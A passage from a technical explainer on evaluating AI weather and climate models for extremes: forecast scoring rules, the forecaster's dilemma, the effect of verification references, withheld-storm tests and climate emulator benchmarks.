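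Selecting extremes also makes good forecasts look as if they had a ceiling. In the example, the ideal forecast is too low by an average of 4.6 degrees on days above 33°C, 7.1 degrees on days above 36 and 9.8 degrees on days above 39. The shortfall grows almost linearly with the threshold, even though the forecast has no ceiling. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that raising the threshold never shrinks the shortfall of an ideal mean forecast if the information behind the forecast stays the same. The rising errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not, on their own, evidence of a ceiling.

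But the dilemma does not fully explain why HRES did better. If HRES had drawn a temperature at random from the true distribution each day, its forecasts on days above 36°C would have been too low by the same 7.1 degrees on average, and its squared error would have been about 61, worse than the ideal mean forecast's 52. HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have predicted extremes too often, like the forecaster who always says 37.1. It may have had better information about the coming days, or the dataset used as the truth may have favored it. The AI models' forecasts may also have differed from the true conditional mean.

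Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran two checks that reduce it. The first counted false alarms as well as missed records, at a range of warning thresholds. The second covered only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better in both. The second check leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict, so it covers far fewer cases.

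### Scores for probabilities

A probabilistic forecast avoids the awkward choice of a single value. For the town above, it can state a 30 percent chance of 40°C. The simplest way to score a probability is the Brier score,

$$\text{BS} = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability of an event and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who states 30 percent scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it survives. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, which is lowest when $p = q$. The Brier score is therefore a proper score: a forecaster can't improve the expected result by stating anything other than the true probability.

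The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the stated probability that the temperature will be $z$ or lower, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the observed temperature $y$ was $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. At each $z$, the squared bracket is the Brier score for the event "at most $z$ degrees", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. The result is in degrees, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error.

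To concentrate on extremes, evaluators can start the sum at a threshold $t$, such as the old record:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F, y) = \int_{t}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

This threshold-weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after raising every forecast and observed value below $t$ to $t$. With $t$ at 36°C, predicting 25°C on a day that reaches 33°C incurs no penalty, because both values are raised to 36°C. If the forecast for that day is 38°C, the penalty is 2 degrees. The score includes days without an extreme, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

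The table gives the expected scores for the normal distribution above. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Squared error, days above 36°C | Squared error, all days | Brier score for "above 36°C" | CRPS | twCRPS above 36°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30°C | 52 | 9 | 0.0228 | 2.39 | 0.0255 |
| Always 37.1°C | 1 | 60 | 0.977 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| A new random draw each day | 61 | 18 | 0.0445 | 3.39 | 0.0503 |
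| The true distribution | – | – | 0.0222 | 1.69 | 0.0252 |

The true distribution has the best score in the last three columns. Its lead over "always 30" is tiny in the two columns about extremes because nobody in this example can foresee which days will be hot. A real forecasting system can get a much larger lead by raising its probabilities of hot days before a heat wave.

### Information and miscalibration

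A forecast can score badly because it contains little information about what will happen. It can also contain plenty of information but state it wrongly, like a thermometer that always reads three degrees too low. To separate the two, statisticians compare each forecast $X$ with $E[Y \mid X]$, the average outcome on the occasions when the forecast was $X$. For squared error,

$$E[(X-Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) - \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E\big[(X - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

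The first term is the natural variation in the weather, which is the same for every model. The second is the information content, also called discrimination. A user learns more from a forecast when the average outcome differs more from one forecast value to another. The last term is miscalibration, which measures the gap between the forecast and the average outcome that follows it. For the faulty thermometer this term is 9, and adding three degrees to every reading removes it.

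The formula also shows why a single simulation has a larger error than the mean forecast. Suppose the best mean forecast varies from day to day around 30°C with a standard deviation of 4, and actual temperatures vary around that forecast with a standard deviation of 3. Both distributions are normal, and the total variance is 16 + 9 = 25. The mean forecast has an information content of 16 and no miscalibration, so its error is 9. A single simulation, drawn at random around the same mean with the same standard deviation of 3, has an information content of about 10.2 and a miscalibration of about 3.2, so its error is 18.

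Part of the loss occurs because noise in the draw hides information. The draws also overstate departures from normal. When a draw is 5 degrees above normal, the actual temperature averages only 3.2 degrees above. By this measure, a single run from even a perfect physics-based model looks miscalibrated, although it is a realistic example of what could happen.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about extremes each deterministic forecast contained after removing its miscalibration. For each model, grid cell and lead time, they fitted a distribution of outcomes to every forecast value, assuming only that a higher forecast should never make high outcomes less likely. They fitted these distributions on the test data, which gives every model the best recalibration possible under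 that assumption, and then calculated the threshold-weighted CRPS.

On forecasts for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall at every lead time tested when all models were scored against ERA5. A forecaster could use forecasts like these even if their raw values are too low. For example, if temperatures above 36°C have often followed a model's forecasts of 34°C, a new forecast of 34°C is a reason to consider a heat warning.

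The method is harder to use for new records. In practice the forecaster has to fit the distributions to past data, and with this method they contain only values that have already occurred, so every model's forecast would give a zero chance of breaking the record. Biegert and colleagues tested the method on new data for less extreme thresholds. When they fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly stayed the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

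### One set of forecasts, three rankings

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) scored one set of forecasts for 2022 in several ways. It compared HRES with versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora that start from the same ECMWF analysis as HRES, and used that analysis as the truth for all four models.

When the team scored only record-breaking cases, HRES generally had the lowest errors for heat, cold and wind at all lead times, as in the original study. The team then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which includes all cases but assigns no error when both the forecast and the outcome stay within the old record. On this score, HRES came last at longer lead times, and Aurora generally came first. After the team recalibrated every model and applied the threshold-weighted CRPS, the order was mixed.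 HRES was best at short lead times, but Aurora and GraphCast overtook it on cold records at medium and long lead times.

The rates of missed records and false alarms explain much of the reversal. The table shows both as counts per 100 records that occurred. It counts records by grid cell and time, and combines lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat: correct / false alarms | Cold: correct / false alarms | Wind: correct / false alarms |
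|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 6 |

HRES correctly predicted more records of every type, but it also produced many more false alarms. A score that covers only actual records omits those false alarms. They made up 65 to 86 percent of HRES's total penalty under the threshold-weighted squared error.

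That score is also biased, because it penalizes false alarms more than misses. If the old record is 36°C, predicting 35 on a day that reaches 37 gets a penalty of 1, while predicting 37 on a day that reaches 35 gets a penalty of 3. Predicting the conditional mean still gives the best expected score, so the score suits models trained to predict the mean. A city that would rather open its cooling centres unnecessarily three times than fail to open them once when they are needed should not use this score to choose its forecast.

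The four models had similar information content, though Pangu-Weather's was somewhat lower. They differed mainly in miscalibration, which was largest for HRES at longer lead times. Some miscalibration is unavoidable for a single simulation, as the random draw showed. HRES also predicted 52 percent more heat records than occurred, which probably helped it on the heat records in the first test. Overprediction cannot explain the results for cold and wind, where HRES predicted about the right number of records.

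### Ensembles on heat, cold and wind

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch between means and single simulations by comparing ensembles. They tested two probabilistic AI models from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), against ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They evaluated forecasts of heat on land in 2022, up to five days ahead, treating ECMWF's analysis as the truth.

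At a lead time of three days, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24 percent lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 percent lower. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar results. Overall, records occurred about as often as both AI models predicted, but 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 percent of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heat wave, the temperature in London exceeded every physics-based member's forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

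Most weather services correct a model's raw output statistically before issuing forecasts, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble corrected using its errors from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but it predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14 percent better than the raw ensemble's. Much of the raw ensemble's error on records was therefore a correctable bias, but correcting it did not eliminate the gap with the AI models.

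Wessel and colleagues also suggest that HRES had low errors on records because a single simulation does not shrink towards the mean. This cannot fully explain the result. HRES was hotter than the ensemble's average in more than 80 percent of record cases, while a random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be hotter about half the time. HRES may also have benefited from running on a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, or from being scored against the analysis it starts from.

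Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, and to lead times of up to ten days. They compared four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast) with ECMWF's on a coarser grid, using ERA5 as the main reference. To test whether skill lasts far beyond past experience, they raised the threshold above the old record in steps, each a fraction of the local year-to-year standard deviation of that month's extremes.

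For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34 percent lower than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record, and 55 to 62 percent lower two standard deviations beyond it. A ceiling would be expected to shrink the AI models' advantage beyond the record, but the advantage grew. For cold, the AI models kept an advantage in almost every test, though for three of the models it shrank as the threshold moved further beyond the record.

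The AI models did less well on wind. Two days ahead, at the old record, three of them beat the physics-based ensemble by 16 to 19 percent, but GenCast-mini was 29 percent worse. At ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5 percent worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead throughout.

At the highest threshold, much of the AI models' advantage on heat came from avoiding false alarms. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time in 2022 exceeded that threshold, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. The AI models' growing advantage therefore doesn't mean that they forecast the worst heat especially well. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble's. This doesn't show that the physics-based forecasts were better either, because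 selecting only those cases brings back the forecaster's dilemma, which favours the ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often.

The physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in one study and far too much extreme heat in the other. Both results can be right because the studies used different grids, thresholds and references. Van Velthoven and colleagues suspect that part of the AI advantage comes from defining records with ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the physics-based ensemble.

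Three of the four later papers rely on 2022, mainly because suitable forecasts were available for that year. They cover the same heat waves, and two of them evaluate WeatherNext 2, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. 2022 was also the third La Niña year in a row, with few heat records near the equator. Biegert and colleagues' June paper covers 2020, but it measures the potential of deterministic forecasts rather than the performance of actual ensembles.

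### Changing only the reference

The choice of verification reference, the dataset treated as the truth, can decide a ranking by itself. ERA5 uses a 2016 version of ECMWF's physics-based model on a grid of about 31 kilometres. In 2022, the analysis that HRES starts from used a newer version and a 9-kilometre grid. The finer grid resolves mountains and coastlines better, and the two datasets also differ in temperature over broad areas such as the tropics. In Wessel and colleagues' data for 2022, only 51 percent of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in the HRES analysis.

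Zhang and colleagues followed the common convention of scoring each model against the dataset it starts from. This avoids penalising a model for small, constant differences between datasets. But they had selected the records from ERA5, so they picked the moments when ERA5 was at its most extreme. The HRES analysis was often milder at those moments, so the AI models often had to match more extreme values than HRES did.

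Van Velthoven and colleagues separated the choice of records from the measurement of errors. The table shows root mean square errors for forecasts two days ahead in 2020. The forecasts and the ERA5 records stay the same, and only the reference for measuring errors changes.

| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 (K) | Heat, against HRES analysis (K) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
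|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

HRES has the largest heat error when scored against ERA5 and the smallest when scored against its own analysis. In the original pairing, HRES's error is 0.87, far below GraphCast's 1.42. The ranking also reverses for cold records and for temperature over the whole year, so the problem isn't confined to extremes. For wind, HRES has the lowest error with either reference. This comparison does not exactly repeat the original study, because Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid and took records from 1979 to 2019.

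Zhang and colleagues also tested the models against a common reference, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's analysis. HRES won again, but the reference was HRES's own analysis. ERA5 would have favoured the models trained on it. Scoring forecasts against WP-MIP's collection of analyses from several centres could show how much the choice of reference matters, but no analysis is independent of the model used to produce it.

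The ensemble results also depend on the reference used for scoring. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their advantage on heat records, and the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score on three-day forecasts for midnight Greenwich time. By contrast, in 2020 a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against the HRES analysis.

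Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, defining records by each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19 percent better at three and a half days, when it was daytime over most land. WeatherGen's was 7 and 16 percent better. These gains are smaller than those against ECMWF's analysis but are the strongest evidence for the AI ensembles, because neither model trained directly on the station data. The stations aren't a fully independent test, since both ERA5 and the HRES analysis use their measurements. Despite the gains, half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles.

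### What users of deterministic forecasts can still take from the finding

The original finding holds as a practical warning about single-valued AI forecasts. Anyone who acts only when such a forecast crosses the record will miss most records, even if the forecast is behaving as a conditional mean should. In 2022 the three AI models missed 65 to 94 percent of cold records and at least 90 percent of wind records.

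Whether HRES is better than Aurora for the user depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 heat records in 2022, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. These ratios come from one year and from scores against HRES's own analysis, so they probably make HRES look better than it is.

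A user can also keep the AI forecast and lower the warning threshold based on the model's past errors. An AI ensemble is better where available, because it directly gives a probability of a record. The evidence for this is good for heat, though mostly from one year, and weaker for wind.

The case for HRES is strongest for wind. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests, HRES had the lowest errors on observed wind records with every combination of references, two, five and ten days ahead. Selecting observed extremes may still account for part of this advantage. When both HRES and an AI model predicted a wind record, the AI model was more accurate against ERA5.

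These results do not establish the broader claim that AI models cannot predict beyond their training data. Four AI ensembles beat a leading physics-based one on heat beyond the local record, which would be hard to explain if that claim were true. But a local record is a limited test of extrapolation, because a temperature that is new for London in July may be ordinary in Madrid, and global training data include both cities.

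## How can a model be tested on conditions nobody has observed?

Weather that breaks a local record often has precedents elsewhere, but there are none for a world four degrees warmer or a storm stronger than any in the training data. Scientists test models on such conditions by checking the output against physical relations that should hold in any climate, running simplified experiments whose outcome theory predicts, leaving the strongest events out of the training data, or using simulations from a physics-based model in place of observations.

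### Physical checks

Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air. Ullrich and colleagues therefore propose checking that the vapour in the atmosphere increases by about 7 percent per degree of warming, while global rainfall increases by only 1 to 2 percent. Rainfall increases more slowly because vapour releases heat when it condenses, and the atmosphere has to radiate that heat away before more can condense. For four degrees of warming, the yearly totals change by factors of

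$$1.07^4 \approx 1.31, \qquad 1.01^4 \approx 1.04, \qquad 1.02^4 \approx 1.08$$

A model should therefore produce about 31 percent more vapour but only 4 to 8 percent more rain. If its rainfall also rose by 31 percent, it would be condensing far more water than the atmosphere's heat budget allows.

The expected increase in rainfall depends on what causes the warming. The range of 1 to 2 percent per degree applies to warming from carbon dioxide, which also slows the atmosphere's loss of heat and so limits the increase in rainfall. According to Zhang and Merlis, physics-based models produce about 3 percent more rain per degree when a modeller warms the sea without changing carbon dioxide. That is about 13 percent over four degrees. An evaluator who applied the 4 to 8 percent range for four degrees of carbon dioxide warming to such a run would reject an accurate model.

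Other checks work in any climate. Rainfall and humidity can't be negative, a column of air can't rain out more water than it has available, and air near the ground should almost never hold more vapour than its saturation limit. A model that violates these rules is definitely flawed, though the violation may be too small to matter for a particular use.

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Today's weather already shows the link between temperature and vapour, in the differences between the tropics and the poles and between summer and winter, so a network can learn it without any data from a warmer world. The checks also leave out most of what people want to know. Two models could both produce 31 percent more vapour and still disagree about how clouds respond, and therefore about how much carbon dioxide it takes to warm the planet by four degrees.

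### Idealised experiments

Modelers usually test a physics-based model on simpler planets, such as one without mountains or moisture, before they simulate the real Earth. They cannot switch off moisture in a neural network in the same way, because the network has no separate part that handles it. They can instead disturb a calm atmosphere at one place and watch what spreads from there. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with Huawei's Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*.

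They started from the average weather of a season. Pangu-Weather does not leave this average unchanged, so they calculated how much the model changes it in one step and subtracted that change every time:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \left[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\right] + f$$

Here $N$ is one step of the model, $\bar{x}$ is the seasonal average and $f$ is an added influence such as heating. Without a disturbance the atmosphere stays at $\bar{x}$, so the disturbance causes every change in the experiment.

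| Disturbance | What theory predicts | What Pangu-Weather produced |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1°C a day in the tropics, centred on 120°E | Winds converge near the heating, and waves spread to higher latitudes | Both, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere |
| A trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter | Storms form at the surface and spread downstream | A storm within two days and smaller ones behind it; much weaker storms in summer |
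| Low pressure at one level, with no wind around it | Air starts towards the low, then the Earth's rotation turns it until it circles the low | Wind of about 5 m/s after one hour and 10 m/s after three, circling the low after about six |
| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic in late summer | A hurricane forms if the low is strong enough and the air is moist | A hurricane if the low was at least about 5 hPa deep, but none in dry air |

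The effects of each disturbance spread outwards, mostly at realistic speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents that. The third test is especially hard because the training data contain no deep low-pressure system without wind around it.

The results are good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned some of the atmosphere's dynamics and does more than match patterns. They are weaker evidence that its numbers are accurate, because the two researchers compared the outcomes with theory and earlier studies, not with an identical experiment in a physics-based model. All four tests also started from today's average climate, so they don't show how the model would behave in a warmer one.

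Ullrich and colleagues obtained a more mixed result with SFNO, an NVIDIA network whose design Ai2 adapted for ACE. They started it from an invented atmosphere that was the same at every longitude, apart from a small disturbance that should grow into a train of weather systems. These systems developed and the model remained stable. But the outlines of continents and mountain ranges soon appeared in the temperature and other fields, although nothing in the starting state indicated their locations. Every training example had come from the real Earth, and the network had learned its geography.

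A network that has absorbed the Earth's geography can still forecast the weather, because the real continents stay where they are, but it can't be used to find out how a mountain range affects the climate. The network may also have absorbed other fixed features of its training period, including the typical temperature of each place, which is a reason to doubt warming experiments run with it.

Ullrich and colleagues also suggest testing causality by disturbing a single grid cell and checking that no effect travels faster than sound. This test is weaker for models with long time steps, because sound covers about 7,000 kilometres in six hours and could reach every point on Earth in 24. Adding a puff of smoke or moisture is a stricter test, because it can travel no faster than the wind. Even a wind of 100 metres per second would carry it only about 2,200 kilometres in six hours.

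### Withheld storms

An evaluator can test whether a model can predict events more extreme than any in its training data by withholding the most extreme known events from training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of NVIDIA's FourCastNet and tested it on the strongest ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

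The team prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full dataset;
- a set without any moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data;
- a set of the same size that keeps all the strong storms and leaves out other moments at random;
- a set without strong storms in the North Atlantic only;
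- a set without strong storms in the western Pacific only.

They trained five networks on each set from different random starting values, for a total of 25. Training each network took about a week on four graphics processors. The test covered the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5, which they defined as a central pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

The networks trained on the full data predicted the storms' intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Those trained on the randomly reduced data did about equally well, so having less data did not by itself hurt the forecasts. The networks trained without any strong tropical storms failed. Their storms stopped deepening at around 980 hPa, only slightly beyond the strongest in their training data. When the team started them from a storm already stronger than that, they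 predicted it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no indication that the forecast was wrong.

The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because all three groups of networks had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and the tracks of strong storms.

Networks trained without one ocean's strong tropical cyclones forecast such storms there much better than networks trained without strong tropical cyclones from any ocean. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. The training data for all the networks included equally low pressures in winter storms outside the tropics, but this didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing vapour. FourCastNet could generalise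 to a new place only if its training data included the same kind of storm at similar strength. Similarly, Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles did well on local heat records when such temperatures had already occurred elsewhere.

In a real cyclone, at heights where friction is small, the inward pull of low pressure balances the outward effects of rotation. In forecasts from both the successful and the failing networks, this balance broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Forcing a model to respect the balance therefore might not enable it to predict unseen storms. The result also shows that a model can fail a physical check and still produce useful forecasts.

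Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early deterministic model, because it took little compute to train. Its tendency to smooth out extremes can't explain their result, since the networks trained with and without strong storms share it. They expect a similar result from newer models because those models learn in much the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But the models had trained on strong storms, so the test doesn't show whether they could forecast such storms without having trained on any.

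A model in daily use will normally have trained on every strong storm in the record, so this weakness affects its users only when a storm is stronger than all of those. The problem is more serious for climate, where fast AI models are attractive partly because they can simulate thousands of years of weather to estimate how often very rare storms occur. If a model can't produce storms stronger than those in its 40 years of training data, running it for longer won't produce them either.

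### Simulated worlds

Physics-based models have simulated many futures, so an AI model, called an emulator, can train on some of them and predict the others. *ClimateBench v1.0*, by Watson-Parris, Rao and colleagues, presents a benchmark of this kind built from runs of the Norwegian climate model NorESM2. An emulator receives the emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot, and must predict yearly maps of temperature, the difference between day and night temperatures, rainfall and heavy rainfall. The training data contain 753 simulated years from three versions of the past and three future scenarios. The test covers 2080 to 2100 in a fourth scenario, whose emissions lie between the lowest and the two highest in the training set. An emulator can therefore do well by interpolating, which is much easier than predicting a climate outside the range it has seen.

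Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, built the linear regression that, as mentioned earlier, beat ClimaX on three of these four variables. The method, called linear pattern scaling, consists of two straight-line fits:

$$\bar{T} = w\,x + b, \qquad y_i = w_i\,\bar{T} + b_i$$

The first line predicts global temperature $\bar{T}$ from the total carbon dioxide emitted so far, $x$. The second predicts the local value $y_i$ in grid cell $i$, such as rainfall, from global temperature. The method ignores the other three pollutants. The table compares it with ClimaX, a network that other researchers had cited as the best on this benchmark. The scores are normalised errors in the maps averaged over the 21 test years, and lower is better.

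| | Linear scaling (about 28,000 parameters) | ClimaX (108 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Day–night temperature range | 8.02 | 6.69 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |

ClimaX predicted the day–night temperature range better than the linear method, which ignores soot and sulphur even though the range depends strongly on them. ClimaX also predicted yearly global average rainfall better, and each method won six of the benchmark's twelve scores. Still, it is surprising that a one-line equation beat a large network on maps of rainfall, because rainfall does not respond linearly to warming.

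Part of the explanation is internal variability, the chance variation that remains in the targets because they average only three runs. Averaging $n$ runs divides this variation by $\sqrt{n}$, so three runs leave 58 percent of the variation in a single run, while 50 runs would leave 14 percent. Some of what remains is decades-long swings that look much like a response to emissions, and a flexible network can fit these swings where a straight line can't.

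Lütjens and colleagues tested this explanation using 50 runs of each scenario from a German climate model. They trained the linear method and a smaller network, called CNN-LSTM, on averages of between 1 and 50 runs, and scored both against the average of all 50. For rainfall, the linear method was better with three runs, the two were about equal with six, and the network was better with more. With all 50 runs, the network had a 5 percent lower error for rainfall, but the linear method had a 27 percent lower error for temperature. Some selections of three runs favoured the network on rainfall, so the original comparison could have favoured it by chance.

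The network's narrow win on rainfall also needs caution because the team stopped training it when its error on the test data stopped improving, which gave it some advantage. The linear method won on temperature despite that advantage, which makes its win more convincing. But neither result shows that linear methods are enough in general. The test used a middling scenario of steady warming, which is close to the best case for a linear method. Lütjens and colleagues note that pattern scaling is known to break down for the local effects of soot and sulphur, and for scenarios in which temperature peaks and then falls.

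A ranking can also depend on which physics-based model supplies the data. Kaltenborn, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *ClimateSet*, prepared data from 36 climate models and trained four networks separately on each of six of them. A network called ConvLSTM clearly beat ClimaX on the Norwegian model, but ClimaX did better across the six models. U-Net, a fairly simple network, beat both on all six. After the team changed how it trained ClimaX, however, ClimaX beat U-Net on most of them. A network's result on one climate model may therefore reflect the choice of climate model, the effort put into training the network or the network's quality. The team used only one run of each climate model, so chance variations may also have affected these rankings.

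The test is harder for emulators that simulate the weather step by step. Beucler and colleagues describe ACE2-SOM, which Ai2 trained on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model coupled to a simple ocean, with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. ACE2-SOM reproduced an unseen climate with tripled carbon dioxide well, including the increase in extreme rainfall. Ai2 then quadrupled carbon dioxide suddenly. In SHiELD, the air warmed slowly because the ocean below takes years to heat up. In ACE2-SOM, the atmosphere reached its final, much warmer state within about 90 days, with no physical source for the added heat. High carbon dioxide had always appeared with a warm ocean in the training data, so the emulator could not learn their separate effects.

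### Warming the sea by two degrees

Zhang and Merlis used a physics-based comparison to test AI models trained on reanalysis. With each of cBottle, ACE2 and NeuralGCM, they simulated ten years with normal sea surface temperatures and ten years with those temperatures raised by 2 degrees everywhere. The comparison included the same pair of simulations from AM4, the atmosphere component of NOAA's CM4. They chose 2 degrees instead of the customary 4 to keep the AI models closer to their training data.

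| Response to warmer seas | cBottle | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | AM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme daily rainfall in the tropics, per degree | +4.5% | +3.1% | +3.8% | +4.6% |
| Land temperature | Warms too little | Warms in some regions, cools in others | Warms more than the sea | Warms more than the sea |
| Air high above the tropics | Little extra warming | Little extra warming | Strong extra warming | Strong extra warming |
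| Energy the planet loses to space | Falls | Rises too little | Not available | Rises |

Rainfall was the AI models' best result. All three increased the global total by an amount similar to AM4's, and ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduced the tendency of wet regions to get wetter and dry ones drier. (cBottle doesn't output the evaporation needed for that check.)

However, the agreement on total rainfall came partly from two errors that cancelled, so checking only the global total would have missed both. In the tropics, heavy rain begins once a column of air contains about 50 millimetres of water. In a warmer climate, this threshold should rise, and rain in the wettest columns should become heavier. The AI models generally raised the threshold too little, which produces too much rain, but also increased the rain in the wettest columns too little.

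The radiation results are harder to excuse, because a warmer planet has to lose more energy to space or it would go on warming without limit. With warmer seas, cBottle's planet absorbed so much more sunlight that it gained energy overall. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the ocean, cBottle responded in the right direction. The training data include El Niños, which resemble these warm patches, but nothing that resembles warming everywhere at once.

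NeuralGCM came closest to AM4, which Zhang and Merlis attribute to its physics core, which uses equations to link winds to temperatures. But it cooled the stratosphere much more than AM4 did, and it became unstable with one set of sea temperatures and on some types of processor. In AIMIP's later runs with warmer seas, newer versions of the models showed the same split over land temperatures. The two studies are not fully independent, since both used the same physics-based atmosphere for comparison.

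### Replaying real events in a warmer climate

A more practical experiment is to take a disaster that people remember and simulate it in a warmer world. Pallotta and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Shiheng Duan and others in which NeuralGCM reproduced the heat wave that struck the Pacific Northwest in 2021. Observations can check the hindcast of the original event, but not the warmer replay. Duan and colleagues warned that the replay might make future heat waves too mild because NeuralGCM has no land component and so does not simulate how dry soil heats the air above it.

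*WIND* (2026) applies the idea to Storm Bernd, which caused the German floods of July 2021. Its AI model simulates the storm in a world 2 degrees warmer with 14 percent more water vapour, based on the rule of 7 percent per degree of warming. The developers hold the global averages of temperature and moisture at these higher values throughout the run and let local weather develop freely. If they warmed only the starting state, the model would drift back towards the climate of its training data.

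This keeps the simulated world warm but limits what the experiment can test. The developers have prescribed the warming and the extra vapour, so the model passes checks on both automatically. The model predicts the local weather, such as how much more rain falls on western Germany, but there are no observations to check this against. A physics-based model could simulate the same storm for comparison, but nobody could be sure that it was right either.

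### Is matching physics-based models the right standard?

Theory supplies part of the answer in physical checks and idealised experiments. When evaluators withhold a storm from a model, they know exactly what the storm did. For a whole future climate, the only complete answer comes from another model, which may be wrong.

Physics-based models are still a reasonable standard because their projections of global temperature have mostly held up. Some of their results, such as the extra warming over land, also have explanations that do not depend on any one model. An AI model that cools the land when the sea warms contradicts both that explanation and AM4. An emulator's purpose is to match the physics-based model it was trained on. A city planner who wants to know what NorESM2 would project for a new emissions scenario needs an emulator that reproduces NorESM2's results, including its errors.

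The argument against treating physics-based models as the truth is that they can share the same errors. Most CMIP6 models failed to reproduce the recent cooling of the eastern tropical Pacific, so an AI model that had correctly learned what causes it would score lower for disagreeing with them. Something similar may already have happened in the Arctic. Pallotta and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ACE2 and NeuralGCM reproduced the region's unusually fast warming better than physics-based models did. An evaluation that used the physics-based models as the truth would have counted that improvement as error.

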